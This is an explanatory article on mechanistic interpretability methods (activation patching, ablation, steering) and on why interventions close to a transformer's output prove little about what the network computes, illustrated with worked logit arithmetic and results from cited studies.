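# When causal interventions near a neural network's output prove very little

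## What patching, ablation and steering are, and what they are used to prove

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. The procedure a large language model uses to complete a sentence or refuse a request comes from training rather than from a programmer. It takes the form of billions of numbers, so researchers have to work out afterwards which parts matter for which behaviour. The simplest method is observation. A researcher records the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while processing a text, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that a highly accurate probe shows a correlation but gives no evidence that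 the network uses the property in its predictions.

In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation while the network runs, lets the rest of the computation proceed from the changed value, and checks the output. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different input. Ablation removes a component's contribution, and steering adds a chosen vector to push behaviour in one direction. If the output changes, researchers often conclude that they have found where, or even how, the network does something. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that patching permits "definitive causal claims". That is fair for a narrow claim about cause and effect in the runs tested, but much less so for the broader claims that people draw from the same experiment. The problem is worst close to the network's output, where changing an activation has the predicted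 effect for almost any network and any hypothesis.

### From prompt to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

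A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, never from later ones. The feedforward block then works on each position separately. Neither overwrites the stream, since both add their output to it:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + feedforward output

After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector. In many current models it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and applies learned weights. The unembedding, a final matrix, then turns the result into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

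logits = unembedding applied to (normalised last residual-stream vector)

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The model makes a prediction at every position, but the next token of the text comes from the prediction at the last token of the prompt.

Some recent models have more than one residual stream. DeepSeek's V4 models (2026) have several in parallel, and learned matrices mix them at each layer. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) warn that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, set two of them to zero and then restored one. Averaged over layers, this undid between 58 and 84 per cent of the shift that zeroing the pair had caused in the model's output, depending on the pair. If a researcher patches one stream in such a model, the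 others probably hold much of the same information.

### One experiment in three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The logits below are invented.

In the donor run, the researcher gives the model the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations. In the recipient run, the researcher gives the unmodified model the Colosseum prompt. The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen layer and token position the researcher replaces the residual-stream vector with the one saved from the donor run. The model runs as usual up to that point, then recomputes everything that depends on the replaced vector.

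| Run | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor (Eiffel Tower) | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Recipient (Colosseum) | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Patched (Colosseum, one vector replaced) | 13 | 9 | +4 |

The logit difference is the score of one answer token minus the score of a rival. It is a convenient measure because only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 1 to every logit changes nothing. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer it to probability, which exaggerates effects near a threshold. A component that adds 2 to the answer's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

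The patch score is the share of the gap between the recipient and donor runs that the patch closes:

patch score = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient) = (4 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 8/10 = 0.8

A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means it fully reproduced the donor's. Scores can also fall outside this range. For example, a patched difference of +7 would give 1.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a sign that the patched site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the network, not as an error in the definition.

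A patch can get a positive score even when nothing about Paris has reached the output. If the patch simply breaks the computation, so that "Paris" and "Rome" both end up with a logit of 5, the difference is 0 and the patch score is 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits, and in the table the logit for "Paris" does rise, from 8 to 13. As a different safeguard, *Test, then Route* (2026), which uses the same score, counts an answer as changed only if the two candidate answers together hold at least 30 per cent of the probability.

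A patching result is always about the difference between two particular prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Zhang and Nanda swap the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens, so that positions in the two runs correspond. The comparison largely excludes whatever the prompts share, such as being English sentences about a location. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a patch between the Colosseum and the Louvre traces the landmark, while a patch from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt traces the language.

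Lincroft and colleagues ran the experiment on a real model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with both prompts ending in "is in the city of". When they copied the vector at "Tower" after layer 20 onto the last token of "Colosseum", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

### Restoring and corrupting

In many experiments only one of the two prompts produces the behaviour under study. Researchers call that prompt clean and the other corrupted, and they can patch in either direction. A restoring patch, or denoising, copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. A corrupting patch, or noising, copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary for the behaviour. The two results need not agree.

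Heimersheim and Nanda show that restoring and corrupting components can give different results. They imagine three components, A, B and C, inside a larger network. Only C feeds the output, and it is active only when A and B are both active, as in an AND gate. In the corrupted run A and B are both off, so restoring just one of them does not activate C. A researcher who only restores components, one at a time, will find C and dismiss A and B. Corrupting components one at a time in the clean run finds all three, because switching off either A or B also switches off C.

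The results reverse with an OR gate, where either A or B is enough to activate C. Restoring either one alone turns C on, but corrupting A alone leaves C on because B still activates it.

| Gate | Restoring A alone | Corrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | no effect, A looks irrelevant | behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | behaviour returns | no effect, A looks irrelevant |

Their second example is closer to a language model. A hypothetical model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head first copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Corrupting reveals the head, the neuron and both input words. Restoring one component at a time reveals only the neuron. The neuron's clean value already reflects the clean values of everything that feeds it, so restoring it brings the behaviour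 back even though the head is still corrupted.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such gates in GPT-2 Small, an old, small OpenAI model and a standard test subject. They patched in both directions and classed a connection as AND if only corrupting patches found it, and as OR if only restoring patches did. The OR gates almost always joined connections with the same function, which suggests that those connections are backups for one another. Removing one input of an OR gate barely changed the output. The AND gates typically joined connections with different functions. Most methods for finding circuits (subnetworks that researchers credit with a task) use only corrupting patches, so they tend to miss some of the backups. Finding no effect in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component does not matter.

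### Ablation and steering

Ablation is older and cruder than patching between matched prompts. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input. A corrupting patch is an ablation of the last kind. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, so zeroing an activation can put the model into a state that normal text never produces. Ablation is also unspecific. If zeroing a component spoils the answer about the Colosseum, the component may have supplied the landmark or, just as easily, the fact that the sentence is in English.

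Backup components also distort the measurement. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which later components compensated for about 70 per cent of the effect lost when researchers disabled an earlier one. Ablation would then measure only about 30 per cent of the earlier component's normal contribution.

Steering leaves the existing activation in place and adds to it. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the common recipe: average the activations over two contrasting groups of examples, subtract one average from the other, and add the resulting vector to the residual stream at some layer while the model's weights stay fixed. A multiplier sets the strength and sign of the push:

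steered vector = original vector + strength × steering vector

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies steering to responses that derail. Its vector is the average activation on the derailing items minus the average on the others, and the experiment adds it at layer 40 at every token position. A run at strength zero serves as a control, because any change there must come from the software. Since the vector is built from averages and the experimenter chooses its strength, the steered state may not match any state the model reaches by itself. A change in behaviour shows that the later layers respond to the added vector, but not that the model ever produces a similar shift in its activations without intervention.

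### Four claims that rest on the same result

Researchers use results of this kind to support at least four different claims. In the case of the Eiffel Tower patch they are:

1. The effect claim: changing this activation changes the output.
2. The information claim: this activation carries the information, for example which landmark the prompt is about.
3. The computation claim: the network computes or decides the matter here, for example by looking up the city at this layer.
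4. The generality claim: the finding holds on other inputs.

A single successful patch establishes the effect claim for one pair of prompts, at one layer and position. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) makes the usual argument that if replacing a component's activation changes behaviour, the component is causally involved. This inference is sound as long as "involved" means only that the replacement changes behaviour.

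The information claim gets partial support. The patch moved the output towards "Paris" in particular, so the donor's vector must differ from the recipient's in some way that is enough for the later layers to produce "Paris". The patch does not identify that difference. When Lincroft and colleagues applied the unembedding directly to their layer-20 vector, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. The vector might carry the country, the city, or the identity of the tower, from which later layers retrieve the city. Any of these would change "Rome" to "Paris". Lincroft and colleagues also caution that the patch does not show that the information is only in that vector.

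The claim about computation most often goes beyond the evidence. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example from GPT-2 Small, which completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The corrupted version makes Mary the giver. Patching in activations from the original sentence has an effect at the giver's name, just after the comma, up to about layer 7, and at the final position after layer 8. One explanation is that early layers detect that "John" is repeated, and layers 7 and 8 pass on that fact. But layers 7 and 8 could instead pass on the name "John", and a later layer could rule it out as the answer. Other evidence favours the first explanation, but the patches fit both because they track where the information travels without identifying what the network does with it.

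He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, produced the same ambiguity in trained models whose modules exchange messages. In one model, the answering module forwards an answer from elsewhere, while in another, which differs only in its training data, it works out the answer by combining the message with its own stored facts. Accuracy, ablation and a standard patch gave the same result for both. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that an intervention can show that a component is causally relevant, but that establishing its causal role requires predictions that rival accounts of the component do not share. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the related point that an important activation does not by itself show that the patched module's own parameters implement the capability.

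Much of the literature uses terms that blur this distinction. *Test, then Route*, for example, describes patching the final position at each layer in turn as localizing the band of layers that carries each piece of the computation. Saying that a behaviour or piece of knowledge is localized at a particular place in the network can mean the information claim, the computation claim or both, so readers have to check which one the experiment tested.

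A claim that a result generalises must be tested on other inputs. A single pair of prompts can mislead. Nanda found that GPT-2 Small has a built-in preference for "John" over "Mary" worth about 1 logit, a third of the total logit difference of 3 in that task. This preference cancels only if the researcher also runs the prompts with the names exchanged. Larger test sets help, but they still cover only some conditions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an activation changes the rate of refusal, the researcher may say that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. The result does not show that the activation is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals.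 *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which a steering vector that had a sensible effect on some inputs did nothing on others, or pushed behaviour in the opposite direction.

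## Why an intervention close to the output succeeds whatever the network computes

Suppose a researcher repeats the Eiffel Tower patch at later and later layers, always copying the vector at the final position. At the last layer, the patch turns "Rome" into "Paris" with a score of exactly 1. It would also score 1 in a network with random weights, so the result doesn't depend on anything the network has learned. This follows from a few lines of algebra, and weaker versions of the argument apply to many layers below the last and to steering.

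### Copying the last vector

Let h be the residual-stream vector that leaves the last layer at the final position. Only the normalisation and the unembedding remain, and h is their only input. If the researcher replaces the recipient's h with the donor's, then

patched logits = unembedding applied to (normalised donor h) = donor logits

Every logit now matches the donor run, including those for "Paris" and "Rome". In the invented example, the patched logit difference is +6, so the patch score is (6 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 1. Measuring probability, rank or accuracy instead does not help, because all three are computed from the same logits.

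The derivation makes no assumption about the weights, so it applies even to an untrained network. If such a network has a logit difference of +0.03 on the donor prompt and −0.01 on the recipient prompt, the patched run gives +0.03, and the score is 0.04/0.04 = 1. The score doesn't depend on the hypothesis either. A researcher could describe the last layer as the place where the network recalls cities, detects lies or decides to refuse, and the score would still be 1. The effect claim is true in all these cases, but the derivation guarantees it before anyone runs the model.

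The result does not depend on attention. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) patched Mamba-130M, a recurrent language model, and describes the perfect recovery at its final block as trivial for the same reason. Recovery one block earlier was 97.5 and 98.4 per cent in two cases. These figures are somewhat informative because a block of learned computation still follows the patch.

Patching the last layer is a useful test of the software, because if the patch does not score 1, the code is probably copying the wrong vector. Jiang describes two ways this can happen unnoticed. In the GPT-NeoX family, the standard list of hidden states ends with the vector after the final normalisation, so a researcher who writes that vector back into the stream normalises it twice. A Mamba block returns its own output and the earlier stream separately. Saving only the stream gives a vector from one block too early,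 which differs from the right one by more than 90 per cent of its length at either end of the network.

### Cutting every path from input to output

A set of activations separates input from output if every path through the network to the logits from a token that differs between the two prompts passes through the set. If the researcher gives every activation in such a set its donor value, the output must be the donor's. The last vector is one such set.

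Suppose an activation outside the set can affect the logits without going through the set. Its inputs come from the set, from other activations of the same kind, or from tokens that the prompts share. If we work forwards through the network, each of these inputs has its donor value, so the activation does too. The same reasoning applies to the logits, so they also have their donor values.

| What the researcher copies | Why it cuts every path |
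|---|---|
| The tokens that differ | This simply replaces the prompt |
| The residual stream at all positions after any one layer | Later layers have no other input |
| The last residual-stream vector at the final position | The logits have no other input |
| What attention reads from the differing positions, in every layer | Other positions can receive the difference in no other way |

The second row means that patching all positions scores 1 at every layer from 3 to 30. A researcher can leave out the positions before the first differing token, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so those activations are already the same in both runs. In a model with four parallel residual streams, the patch has to copy all four.

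*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) contains an example of the case in the last row of the table. Gao and Gao gave models a list of sentences labelled with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", followed by a new sentence to label. Swapping the two labels throughout the list reverses the right answer. At each position, attention uses a key, which determines how strongly other positions attend to it, and a value, which is the content they copy. Gao and Gao replaced the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer with those from the swapped prompt. In Qwen3-4B, this shifted the log-probability of the correct label relative to the other by −7.18, exactly as much as swapping the labels in the prompt did.

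They do not count the patch as evidence about the model, and write that it "only checks the harness". Their layer-by-layer proof also holds for a randomly initialised transformer, and when the differing positions carry no information about the task. A reviewer had pointed out the problem and confirmed it on random transformers.

Their narrower patches do provide evidence about the model. Patching only the values, and only in layers 21 to 29, produced 86 per cent of the effect. In the eight heads that read the labels most sharply, patching the values moved the score by −2.16, while patching the keys moved it by +0.56, in the wrong direction. None of these numbers follows from the separating-set argument, and they support the view that the values carry the identity of the label and that the model reads it in the upper layers.

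Heimersheim and Nanda say that a successful restoring patch identifies a "cross-section" of the circuit. Any complete cut through the network is one, so a high score is more informative when the patch is smaller and leaves more paths open.

### What a final-position patch measures at an earlier layer

Below the last layer, a patch at the final position leaves some paths open. If the researcher patches the vector after layer 20, the last vector is

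last vector = patched vector + later attention outputs + later feedforward outputs

Only the later attention blocks read from the other positions, which still hold the Colosseum run's vectors. The output can therefore differ from the donor's only because of what attention brings in from those positions. If none of that information differs between the runs, the patch scores 1. If some of it differs in a way that affects the answer, the score is usually below 1.

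The score therefore measures whether the final position has already received the information that the two answers depend on, but not whether the network has used it to work out the answer. The later feedforward blocks may still have to do all of that computation.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) shows how sharp the change can be. Yan gave the 32-layer Llama-3-8B sums such as a three-digit addition and copied vectors between prompts, counting a success only if the model gave exactly the donor prompt's total. Copying the vector at the final position never worked up to layer 16 and always worked from layer 17. Copying the vectors at all the other positions worked about 99 per cent of the time up to layer 16 and almost never afterwards. Removing attention from layer 17 onwards reduced accuracy to about zero, but removing it only from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9 per cent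 of the answers correct, so layer 17 is evidently the last layer at which the final position needs information from other positions.

The patch alone does not show what the vector at layer 17 holds, because fifteen feedforward blocks follow that layer. If the vector held the numbers 210 and 213, and later blocks added them, copying it would produce 423 just as reliably as if it already held the total. Yan's other experiments, which try to change one digit of the total by adding a learned direction, give more direct evidence on that question.

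A patch at an early layer can fail even when it copies a relevant position. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, patching a single position had no effect in layers 0 to 17, because later layers could still read the instruction elsewhere in the prompt. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model that writes codes for passages in notes. Swapping the vector at the code token had no effect before layer 16, but from layer 24 onward the donor's vector determined the decision. Attention brought in the relevant information between those layers.

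*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) traces such a handover between positions. It copies vectors from a prompt with the original names into one with the names swapped, and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct description returns. Patching the names restored 0.93 of it in early layers and almost none later. Patching certain marker tokens restored less than 0.05 before layer 13 and more than half from layer 16 on. Patching names, markers and descriptions together restored at least 0.86 at every layer, as expected, because together they cut nearly all the paths. Almost any model would show this steady total, so the informative result is the layer at which the effect moves from names to markers.

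*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) gives a rough idea of how far below the last layer a high score is still unsurprising. Replacing the vectors of previous tokens with random ones in up to the top 30 per cent of layers caused little or no loss of performance. On such tasks, the final position has already received nearly all the information it needs before those layers, so a patch there should score close to 1 whatever the researcher believes the layer does. The boundary varies with the task and the model.

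### Steering along the answer's own direction

Steering close to the output has a similar shortcut. The unembedding has one row of numbers for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Ferrando and colleagues explain that one can fold the normalisation's learned weights into the unembedding. With root-mean-square normalisation, this leaves only division by a single number s, the scale of the vector. So

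logit difference = (row for "Paris" − row for "Rome") · h / s

Call the difference between the two rows d. Now add to h a vector of length a that points along d. If s stays fixed, the logit difference rises by

a × (length of d) / s

If a = 10, d has length 1.5 and s = 5, the logit difference rises by 10 × 1.5 / 5 = 3. This multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20. If "Paris" and "Rome" were equally likely before the intervention, "Paris" is now about 20 times as likely as "Rome". In the Colosseum run, where the logit difference starts at −4, any a above about 13.3 makes "Paris" more likely than "Rome".

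Holding s fixed is a good approximation here. If h has 4,096 entries and a root mean square of 5, its length is 5 × 64 = 320. Adding a vector of length 10 changes that length by at most about 3 per cent.

A random vector of length 10 would typically move the logit difference by only about 0.05, so the chosen direction looks about sixty times as effective as the control. This contrast comes from the unembedding matrix. The researcher could have read d off that matrix without running the network, and the arithmetic is the same if the weights are random. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) scores steering by the logit difference between two answer tokens, as many experiments do. A vector added late enough can score well on that measure through the unembedding alone.

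Few researchers choose d deliberately. They are more likely to train a probe, and a probe trained late in the network on the model's own answers tends to find d anyway. At the last layer the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" exactly when d · h is positive. If the labels record which answer the model preferred, d separates the two groups perfectly. If they record answers sampled from the model, the match is closer still. Considering only these two tokens, the probability of "Paris" is

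1 / (1 + exp(−d · h / s))

Logistic regression, the usual method for training a probe, fits this formula to data. With many examples and a roughly constant s, its weights approach d/s. With fewer examples than the vector has entries, many other directions also separate the groups, and the probe's direction may differ noticeably from d. Labels that record the correct answer give much the same result if the model is usually right.

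Steering with the difference between two groups' average activations is guaranteed to work for an even simpler reason. Every example in the "Paris" group has a positive d · h and every example in the "Rome" group has a negative one, so the "Paris" average minus the "Rome" average has a positive component along d. Adding a large enough multiple of this difference at the last layer will reverse a preference for "Rome" in any network.

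*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reviews the idea that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations, and notes that one formal version applies by construction only to the vector just before the unembedding. A vector added at an earlier layer still travels along the residual stream to the output. But *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that it also changes the input to every later block, and those blocks respond non-linearly. They add their own changes to the stream, so the steering formula becomes less reliable the earlier the researcher intervenes.

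*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found a difference of this kind in trained vectors that improve a model's reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at most layers produced a similar average shift in the last vector, but steering at the last layer produced a qualitatively different one. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the tokens whose unembedding rows best matched the last-layer steering vector included "To" and "So", which suggests that the vector worked partly by promoting particular words. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) similarly measures, at every layer, the angle between each steering vector and its closest unembedding row. For a two-answer experiment, the angle to d is more relevant.

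### Self-repair

Ablations also tend to look stronger near the output, but in their case it is because fewer later components remain to compensate for the damage. This compensation is called self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates two effects of a component on the logits. The direct effect is what the component's output contributes through the residual stream with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logits change when the researcher ablates the component and lets all later layers respond. In a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, tested on 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though damage from an ablation can spread.

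They found two causes. The first was that when they ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In one example, they removed layer 18 and layer 20 partly replaced its contribution. The second cause was that late feedforward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less once the attention that promoted that answer was gone. At middle layers, the two responses together produced the 70 per cent compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. After ablations at layer 23 of 32, compensation accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in how later layers changed. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

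Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

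Part of the repair needs no backup component at all. Removing a head usually makes the residual-stream vector a little shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything left in the vector counts for more. Rushing and Nanda give the change in the logit, for a head with only the normalisation after it, as

change = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

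where s and s′ are the scales before and after the ablation. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the scale shrinks so that s/s′ = 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2 per cent change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Across many layers the normalisation made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, a figure that Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication.

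Self-repair makes it risky to compare ablations across layers. Suppose two components each add 2 logits to the answer, one in the middle of the network and one in the last layer. If later components restore 70 per cent of the loss from ablating the first, the measured effect is 0.6 logits. Ablating the second has an effect close to 2 logits, less whatever the normalisation offsets. The later component looks about three times as important, although both contribute equally in the intact model. Replacing the whole last vector triggers no self-repair, because even the normalisation scale comes from the donor.

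### Where the argument stops

Not every late intervention is trivial. Patching one attention head or one feedforward block in the last layer changes a single path and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. The patch's score can be large, zero or negative, depending on that component's output in the two runs.

Individual heads in late layers can have specific functions. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied two heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 Small that normally lower the scores of certain names. When the three main heads that copy the right name to the output were ablated, these two accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. Gao and Gao identified 24 heads whose outputs lower the score of the most recent label in the prompt. Removing them raised the correct label's log-probability advantage by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. Both sets came from the same layers, so closeness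 to the output cannot explain the difference.

Replacing a larger group of late components needs the same comparison. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) replaced every attention and feedforward output in the last quarter of Llama-3.1-8B at the last position. With outputs from another prompt about the same fact, the model recovered the first token of the right answer in 75.6 per cent of 45 cases. With outputs from a prompt about a different fact, it did so in 6.7 per cent, so the content of the replacement outputs clearly mattered. But replacing the same number of components at random depths recovered the token in 77.8 per cent of cases, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the late layers are special.

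A network can also use the final normalisation to adjust its confidence. A neuron may write in a direction that the unembedding maps nearly to zero, so its direct effect is close to zero when the scale s is held fixed. But if its output raises s from 5 to 6, a logit difference of 6 shrinks to 5, and the odds fall from about 400 to 1 to about 150 to 1. The neuron makes the model less confident without favouring any token, and an analysis that ignores changes in s would miss this effect.

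The guarantee also covers only the next token. No later layer uses the last vector, so a single patch there affects the rest of a response only through the token it changes. Behaviours that extend over many tokens are harder to control this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that, in studies of sentiment and detoxification, steering worked best in the middle layers and weakened towards the final ones. It also reports that steering for refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness in a 28-layer model was most effective at layer 15.

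## How to read a layer-by-layer patching curve

A layer sweep repeats the same patch at every layer and plots the scores as a curve. If the patch is at the final position, the curve must end at 1, by the last-layer algebra above. If both prompts also end in the same token, the curve must start at 0, because the vector at that position is identical in the two runs before the first layer. The curve then has to rise somewhere in between, so late layers will have a larger effect than early ones whatever the network has learned. Only the location and shape of the rise depend on learning.

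### What the rise can show

The score measures what has already reached the final position, so the layer where the curve rises shows when the deciding information arrived there. The curve in *Semantic Gravity Wells* has both an informative and an uninformative part. Qwen2.5-7B had to answer questions without using a certain word, and the patch replaced its final-position vector with the one from a run without this ban. In cases where the model had obeyed the ban, patching at layer 27, the last of its 28 layers (numbered from 0), raised the forbidden word's average probability by 0.38. This increase equals the word's average probability without the ban minus its average probability with the ban, so it can be calculated without patching.

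Up to layer 25, the patch raised the probability by at most 0.07, so most of the ban's effect apparently reached the final position in the last two layers. Some of this late jump may come from measuring probability instead of logits. Where the model had disobeyed the ban, the patch lowered the probability, and this effect reached its full size of about 0.15 by layer 24.

A sharp step in the curve, like the one Yan found in Llama-3-8B, suggests that a single attention layer delivers the information, while a gradual slope suggests that several layers each deliver part of it. But a curve averaged over many prompts will also slope gradually if each prompt has a sharp step at a different layer.

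Two common variations change the value at which the curve ends. If researchers count how often the patched model gives the donor prompt's correct answer, the curve ends at the model's accuracy on the donor prompts. If the donor and the recipient are different models, the curve is certain to end at 1 only if they share the final normalisation and the unembedding.

A patching curve can be correct at the last layer even if the code is wrong for other layers. The first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* patched into a cached state that earlier patches had already altered. The last-layer result doesn't show this error, because the donor's vector overrides everything before it. Running the patching code without changing any activations can expose it, because the output should exactly match the unpatched run. The corrected version includes this check.

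### What a random donor rules out

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to teach small language models tic-tac-toe and examined what the training had changed inside them. In their best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the middle layers changed the most. After training, the activations there represented the game's progress more prominently and whose turn it was less prominently. They then used patching to find where the model selects a move.

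Nagar and Tan built 100 pairs of boards. The boards in a pair differ only in the position of one of the opponent's pieces, and each has a single best move that differs from the other's. They ran the model on one board and replaced the residual-stream vector at the answer position with the one from the other board, the donor. Without a patch, the model played the donor board's best move in 10 cases. With a patch at layer 25 of 28, it did so in 66. Patches at layers 13, 17 and 21 left its behaviour unchanged, and the count was 12 when the layer 25 patch came from an unrelated board. Nagar and Tan conclude that the decision lies in the late layers, after the middle layers that training had reorganised.

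The score of 66 at layer 25 is less impressive than it looks. The model played the best move on 72 of the 100 recipient boards. If it does equally well on the donor boards, a patch at the last layer would score about 72 whatever happens inside the network. At layer 25, only two or three blocks are left to run, depending on whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1, and 66 is already nine-tenths of the way from 10 to 72.

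The random-donor control rules out the possibility that any large disturbance at layer 25 makes the model switch to the other move. It does not rule out that the patch works because it is close to the output. The control would look just as convincing in a network with random weights, where copying the last vector from the paired board always gives that board's output, and copying it from an unrelated board gives the paired board's output only by coincidence. The reported p-value of less than 10⁻¹⁴ for the difference between 66 and 12 doesn't rule it out either, because it shows only that the donor's content matters, which is almost guaranteed this close to the output.

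It is also unclear what the number 12 refers to. In the main text, Nagar and Tan write that an unrelated donor "moves the prediction" in 12 cases, but in the appendix they write that the unrelated board's own move appears in 12 cases. If the number refers to the paired board's best move, it is about what one would expect, since nothing about an unrelated board favours that move. If it refers to the unrelated board's own move, it is surprisingly low for a patch so near the output. That would mean the last few blocks still take in a good deal of information from the board in the prompt, which would be a more interesting result than the headline one.

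The lack of any effect at layer 21 is more informative, because nothing in the architecture requires the curve to rise so late. A quarter of the network remains after that layer, and attention must still bring decisive information about the board to the answer position. The results of *Attend First, Consolidate Later* suggest that this would happen earlier.

A curve with no effect at layer 21 and a large effect at layer 25 shows when the information reaches the patched token, but it fits two accounts of where the network chooses the move. The middle layers may compute the move at the tokens that describe the board, and late attention may only copy the result. Or late attention may copy the positions of the pieces, and the last blocks may use them to compute the move. Both accounts predict this curve, but only the second places the decision in the late layers.

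The pairs also cannot test whether the reorganised features matter. Training had changed the prominence of two facts, whose turn it is and how many pieces are on the board. Moving one piece changes neither, so the donor and the recipient agree on both, and a patch between them leaves both unchanged.

Nagar and Tan tested one of them separately. They took the average difference between boards with X to move and boards with O to move, and added multiples of it at each of six layers. The model never switched from one player's moves to the other's, although random vectors of the same length disrupted its output at extreme strengths. This is reasonable evidence that the direction does not determine the move by itself. However, the prompt still shows whose turn it is, so later layers could have gotten that information from there.

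### When the donor has already seen the answer

A stricter control checks whether the patch can produce something that the recipient's own prompt does not support. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used one in *Belief or Circuitry?*, a study of how models learn from their prompts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long random walks on a graph of 16 nouns, so each word in the prompt was a neighbour of the one before. The graph was either a four-by-four grid with 24 connections or a ring with 16. A model could predict the next word by inferring the shape of the graph, or by looking up which words had followed the current one earlier in the prompt. Induction heads are attention heads that do this kind of lookup.

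The patching experiment paired a prompt from one graph with a prompt from the other that ended in the same word. The score measured how far the patch shifted the model's preference from the neighbours in the recipient's graph to those in the donor's. These are the results for 200 pairs of prompts, each 1,400 tokens long:

| Patched layer | Blocks still to run | Patch score | Logit contrast for held-out connections |
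|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 5 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the late residual stream controls the preference and does not merely encode it. Patching there does change the preference, but a score of 0.987 with one block left would be unremarkable in almost any model. The score of 0.598 at layer 16 is better evidence, because more than half of the preference has reached the final position with fifteen blocks still to run.

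The standard error at layer 16 is 0.013, which for 200 pairs implies a standard deviation of about 0.18. If every pair had scored either 0 or 1, the standard deviation would be about 0.49. The typical pair therefore scores between 0 and 1 at layer 16, and the curve's slope is not just an average of sharp steps.

The last column of the table is the stricter control because it covers only neighbours in the donor's graph whose connection to the current word never appeared in the recipient's prompt. The patched model favours these neighbours from layer 26 on, so it cannot be repeating word pairs from the recipient's prompt.

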